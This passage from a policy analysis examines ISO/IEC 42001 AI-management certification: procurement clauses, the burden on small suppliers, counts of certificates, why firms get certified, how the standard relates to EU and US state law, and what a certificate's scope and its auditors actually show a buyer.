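The United States has proposed a more forceful approach. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, released a draft clause. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would require contracting officers to insert the clause in every contract for AI capabilities. In June, GSA issued a narrower version for contractors that process government data through large language models. A summary by the law firm Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), describes duties on data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development.

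If GSA adopts the clause, contractors will have these duties whether or not they hold an ISO certificate. Their management systems may help them comply, as they would AT&T's suppliers. The clause would let the agency enforce specific rules for handling government data, most of which contractors would set for themselves under ISO certification alone.

### Do certificate requirements shut out small suppliers?

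Small firms may find a certificate requirement much harder to meet than large ones. A ten-person company has to write policies, assess its risks, run internal audits and pay an outside auditor, with less revenue to cover the cost. It may also have no compliance staff. If the company cannot afford to prepare, the buyer loses a bidder that might have had the best product.

The best available evidence on how procurement requirements affect suppliers is the responses to the UK government's consultation on AIME, though AIME is a different tool and the respondents chose to reply. The overwhelming majority agreed that including AIME in government procurement would give suppliers a strong incentive to manage AI well. Most also agreed that it could harm competition, either by deterring small firms from bidding or by letting large firms dominate because they could comply more efficiently. The government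 did not publish an estimate of compliance costs.

These concerns apply more strongly to ISO/IEC 42001. Respondents worried about the time and expertise AIME would take, even though it was a questionnaire that a firm could fill in itself. Certification requires much of the same work, plus a formal management system and repeated outside audits.

Some of the difficulty came from a lack of information. Respondents pointed out that companies that use another provider's AI often cannot find out how that provider trained the model or checked it for bias. Many small suppliers are in this position and have little power to make the provider tell them.

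Buyers can reduce the burden by accepting equivalent proof, which helps a small firm that already governs its AI well but has not paid for certification. It helps less if the firm has to hire a consultant to prove equivalence, or if the buyer's staff reject anything unfamiliar. Buyers could make this easier by publishing a list of accepted evidence before bidding opens.

When a buyer awards points for the certificate instead of requiring it, uncertified firms can still compete, but they have to bid lower to match certified rivals. For example, a tender might give 40 points for price and 5 for certification, with the lowest bid earning all 40 price points and higher bids earning proportionally fewer. If a certified company bids £100,000, an equally good company without a certificate has to bid £87,500 to tie. The uncertified company would give up an eighth of the price each time it met such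 a competitor, so firms that bid often would have a growing reason to get certified.

Respondents also suggested tiers, with lighter requirements for small organisations or low-value contracts, and a gradual introduction to give small firms time to adapt. But size is an imperfect guide to risk. A five-person company can sell software that screens job applicants, and a mistake in it could affect thousands of people. Setting the tiers by what the AI does, as Microsoft once did with its Sensitive Use category, would protect those people better, but some very small suppliers would then face the heaviest requirements.

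In *Our response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials tool*, the CIPD, a professional body for human resources staff, suggested giving small firms more support instead of exemptions if AIME became part of government procurement. Examples, templates and training would make it cheaper to prepare for any of these checks, including an ISO audit, but would not reduce the auditor's fee.

Self-assessment is the cheapest option for suppliers and the easiest to abuse. A firm that wants a contract has a reason to overstate how good its practices are, and respondents warned that the government would need some way to audit the answers. A buyer could check only the winning bidder or a random sample, so most small firms would never pay for an outside review. But the buyer would then need staff who can judge whether a supplier's AI governance is real. With a certificate, it could leave that work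 to the auditor.

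## Has buyers' demand spread the standard, and what does a certificate tell them?

Buyers have probably helped to spread ISO/IEC 42001, but the evidence does not show by how much. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft present their certificates as reassurance for customers, which could mean that customers asked for them or only that the companies expected them to. Marketing, preparation for new laws and the convenience of certification for firms that already hold a security certificate may explain much of the rest of the spread. The standard also appears to be less widespread than its publicity suggests, since companies that promote it put the number of certified organisations worldwide in the hundreds.

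### How many certificates exist?

The ISO Survey, the official count of valid certificates for ISO's management standards, covered ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time in its edition for the end of 2025, according to Global ACI's October 2026 announcement, *ISO Survey 2025*. That edition counts more than 3.28 million accredited certificates across all its standards, but several searches did not turn up the figure for ISO/IEC 42001. The numbers in circulation come from companies with an interest in the standard.

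ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the total at fewer than 500 organisations in early 2026. *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), a page by the training company NovelVista, gives about 350 by mid-2026 and attributes the figure to unnamed "industry compilations". In October, the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group claimed to be one of fewer than 400 holders in *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release about its own certificate. The three figures are close, but they may share a source. A low number also makes a certificate look more exclusive, so these companies have little reason to search for a higher figure.

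If roughly 400 organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, there is one such organisation for about every 240 certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard. GlobalSTD's *ISO SURVEY 2024*, a summary of the previous edition, lists 96,709 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and has no line for ISO/IEC 42001. A large gap is unsurprising because ISO/IEC 27001 dates from 2005.

Future growth figures may overstate real growth, because the survey's totals can also rise when reporting improves. Between the 2023 and 2024 editions, ISO/IEC 27001 certificates rose by 104% and those for ISO 45001, the health and safety standard, by 193%. A new upload rule is a likelier explanation for the near-tripling of health and safety certificates than real growth in a single year. Since October 2024, certification bodies have had to upload their certificates to IAF CertSearch, the accreditation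 forum's database. Earlier in 2024, the database held about half of some 2.4 million certificates, according to IAF (2024). Johnston (2025) reports in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* that uploads had passed 2.5 million by the following January.

The database may still miss some certificates. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not enforce the upload rule, and its *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* warns that even voluntary uploads may break accreditation law. Many German certificates are still included, since Germany was among the ten countries with the most ISO/IEC 27001 certificates in the 2024 figures. The survey also leaves out unaccredited certificates, so its count for ISO/IEC 42001 will be lower than the number of firms that call themselves certified.

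### Did customers make the large AI providers get certified?

AWS announced its certificate in November 2024 and says it gives customers further assurance about AWS's approach to responsible AI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed in January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. The handbook wrongly calls this the first such certification, as AWS and KPMG Australia already had theirs. Microsoft announced a certificate for its Copilot assistant on 25 March 2025. It gave two reasons, additional assurance for customers and help with customers' own compliance (Bell, 2025, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*).

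Microsoft's supplier rules probably did not prompt the earliest of these certificates. AWS announced its certificate within weeks of version 10 of those rules, which was too little time to prepare for certification in response. Microsoft had its own certificate a month before it published version 11.

The large providers may have anticipated demand, since a provider with thousands of business customers can expect many of them to ask how it governs AI. Bell's second reason suggests that certification can also spread from a provider to its customers, because using a certified service makes their own audits a little easier.

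Microsoft's supplier records are probably the best data for testing whether buyers' demands cause certification. If they do, certification should have risen faster among suppliers of Sensitive Use AI than among other AI suppliers while the mandate lasted, and slowed after March 2026.

Surveys of buyers are poor evidence of whether their demand has spread the standard. One widely repeated figure, attributed to the research firm Gartner, is that 83% of procurement teams at Fortune 500 companies plan to require alignment with ISO/IEC 42001 by 2027. The figure isn't reliable enough to use without Gartner's own publication, including how many teams it surveyed and how it worded the question. Even if the figure is correct, it covers only plans to require alignment, which need not involve certification. All 415 companies that the percentage implies could carry out those plans by adding a sentence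 to their supplier codes, without any supplier being audited.

A broader survey suggests that supplier requirements matter, but are not the main reason firms use standards. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* reports 861 responses, mostly from European organisations and smaller firms. Respondents gave quality and safety as their main reasons for adopting standards, while regulation and supplier requirements helped to justify everyday use. The survey covered standards in general, so it can't show whether buyers' demand has spread ISO/IEC 42001.

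### Other reasons to get certified

Many announcements emphasise being first. KPMG (2025) presented its international organisation as the first such body in the Big Four accounting networks to be certified, although its member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States already had certificates. The technology group Dynascale may be the first holder on the Isle of Man, according to Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026). This publicity loses value as more competitors get certified. If companies get certified mainly for marketing, some early holders may let their certificates lapse after three years unless customers have started to ask for them.

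A certificate for the Japanese IT company Uniadex is harder to attribute to customer demand. It covers a generative AI chat application for internal use, according to TÜV Rheinland (2026), which issued the certificate. Outside buyers have little need for assurance about a tool they will never use. Uniadex may have wanted to improve its governance, gain experience with the standard or show customers that it has that experience.

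Some companies also mention regulation. When Cedars Digital (2026), a Singapore company that sells carbon-accounting software, announced its certificate, it referred to the EU's AI Act and argued that competitive advantage is shifting to firms that can govern AI responsibly. An announcement like this combines several motives, and even the company might not know which was decisive.

Firms that already hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate have less work to do to meet ISO/IEC 42001. ISO gives its management standards the same clause numbers and much of the same wording, so a firm can extend its existing internal audits, document controls and management reviews to AI. It still has to add AI-specific work, such as assessing how its AI systems affect people. An auditor can also examine both management systems together, as the British Assessment Bureau did for Dynascale. BSI, a certification body,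 promotes ISO/IEC 42001 to ISO/IEC 27001 holders as a sign of leadership in responsible AI.

This convenience helps explain which firms get certified, but it gives them little reason to do so. If the estimates of a few hundred holders are roughly right, almost all firms with ISO/IEC 27001 certificates have so far decided that the AI certificate is not worth even the reduced effort.

### What the law rewards

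The European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026. Standards bodies in its member countries had to adopt it by September and withdraw any conflicting national standards. This makes the standard easier to cite in European tenders but does not oblige any company to follow it.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company a *presumption of conformity* with the AI Act, meaning that authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements a standard covers. Under Article 40 of the Act, a standard has this effect only once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Standards written for this purpose normally include an annex that matches their clauses to the law, and the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 has none. The European standards bodies drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the quality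 management system that the Act requires of providers of high-risk AI, although ISMS.online calls ISO/IEC 42001 the "leading candidate" for providing a presumption of conformity.

The Act sets requirements for each high-risk AI system, including its data, accuracy and human oversight, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set many of its own criteria. A certified company that sells software for screening job applicants in the EU therefore still has to show that the software meets the Act's requirements, though its management system would provide some of the evidence.

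Some American states have passed laws that protect companies that follow a recognised AI risk framework. Colorado's AI Act, as legislators passed it in 2024, allowed a company that found and corrected a violation to defend itself by showing that it otherwise complied with ISO/IEC 42001, the risk management framework of the US agency NIST, or an equivalent. Legislators later postponed the law, and its current text may differ. The Texas law that took effect in January 2026 protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised AI risk framework. There is a good argument that ISO/IEC 42001 qualifies, although the Texas law does not name it.

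Both states reward companies for following a framework, but neither requires a certificate. A company could build the management system, keep good records and skip the outside audit. The laws therefore give companies a reason to adopt the standard's practices, while paying for certification makes most sense if customers want to see a certificate. Buyers probably have the most influence on the decision to get certified.

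### How did buyers spread earlier standards?

The best-known evidence that buyers can spread a management standard concerns ISO 9000, the family of quality standards that includes ISO 9001. European firms were the first to adopt it in large numbers. In *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (2006), Charles Corbett examined whether these firms then spread it to their suppliers abroad, and whether those suppliers spread it to other firms in their own countries. The results of a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries were consistent with this account. A survey cannot rule out every other explanation, such as exporters being better managed to begin with.

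Carmakers later explicitly required certification to ISO 14001, the environmental standard. In 1999, Ford told its suppliers to certify at least one factory by the end of 2001 and all the factories that supplied it by mid-2003. General Motors set a deadline of the end of 2002. These demands were much stronger than most that AI suppliers face, because the carmakers named the certificate and the date, and losing either customer could ruin a parts maker.

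Even then, suppliers' responses varied. In *Greening the Supply Chain* (2009), Magali Delmas and Ivan Montiel found that car suppliers with highly specialised assets were more likely to adopt ISO 14001 when customers asked. A firm whose machines make parts for one carmaker cannot easily sell to anyone else, so it has more to lose by refusing.

Some AI suppliers are in a similar position to the car-parts maker. A small company that has spent two years fitting its software to one bank's systems would probably get certified if the bank insisted. A company that hosts standard chatbots for hundreds of customers could manage without the bank. The developers of the largest models are even less like the car-parts maker, because most of their customers need them more than they need any one customer. A mandate would therefore work best on specialised firms in the middle of the supply chain, and might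 never influence the companies that train the models.

Buyers' demands are also weaker. Microsoft, the one large company with a documented certificate rule, dropped the requirement within a year of publishing it. A buyer of car parts could also inspect a factory that changed slowly, while an AI provider may replace its model several times between annual audits.

### What can a buyer learn from a certificate?

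A certificate's value to a buyer depends first on its scope, which varies widely between certificates. For example, the Japanese company NTT DATA's certificate covers a single product, according to TÜV Rheinland (2025).

| Holder | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|
| AWS, 2024 | Four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |
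| NTT DATA, 2025 | One generative AI assistant |
| Uniadex, 2026 | One internal chat application |
| Aventra Group, 2026 | Operations, technology infrastructure and core business applications, by its own account |

A certificate with a narrow scope can still be useful. A buyer of NTT DATA's assistant may learn more from a certificate for that product than from one for a whole company, where auditors sample across many systems. But buyers may see "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a website and assume the certificate covers everything the company sells. They can read the scope in a few minutes, and Microsoft makes this easier by putting its certificate and audit report on its customer portal.

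Buyers should also check that the certificate is real. IAF estimated in 2024 that the team running the CertSearch database was detecting 20,000 fake certificates a year across all standards. A buyer who finds a certificate there can be fairly confident it is genuine and accredited. If the certificate is missing, the buyer should ask the certification body before accusing anyone of faking it, particularly if that body is German.

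Even a genuine certificate with the right scope does not measure how well the product works. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings, meaning the auditors found nothing to correct in its management system. A hospital cannot learn from that result how often Transcribe, the AWS speech-to-text service, transcribes the name of a drug incorrectly.

Another weakness is that the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. Industrial plants there hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement at a random group of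 plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

ISO auditors work under the independence rules in ISO/IEC 42006, and accreditation bodies check their work, so the same amount of false reporting is unlikely. But the client still pays the auditor and can choose among competitors in a market that BSI described as "becoming crowded" in November 2025. Accreditation narrows the choice. In Australia and New Zealand, the joint accreditation body had approved only four certification bodies for the standard by September 2026, according to *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026). A large buyer could copy the Gujarat design more closely by choosing the auditor itself, or by paying a second one to recheck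 a few suppliers.

Firms can also pass an audit without changing much in their daily work. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found that facilities certified to ISO 14001 differed in how thoroughly they followed the standard, and that those that followed it well had better environmental performance than those that followed it poorly. All of them held the same certificate, so a customer could not use it to tell them apart.

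Certified firms can still differ from uncertified ones in real ways. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies with and without ISO 9001. Those that adopted it were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Better-run companies may have been more likely to adopt the standard, although the study matched similar companies to reduce this problem. No comparable evidence on ISO/IEC 42001 is available yet, and the oldest certificates are only about two years old.

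For these reasons, Aventra Group goes too far when it claims that its certificate lets customers "entirely bypass" supplier reviews that take months. A customer could reasonably skip general questions about policies and responsibilities, but would still have to ask about its own data and contract terms and check whether the product works.

To answer that last question, the buyer can run its own tests. Suppose a lender wants to buy credit-scoring software. It could run the software on 5,000 past loans whose outcomes it knows, count how often the software rejects borrowers who repaid, and compare the results for men and women. This would take some staff time and might reveal a problem that an ISO auditor would have no reason to look for. The results would apply only to the version tested, so the lender could also require the supplier to announce updates, and repeat the test after each one.
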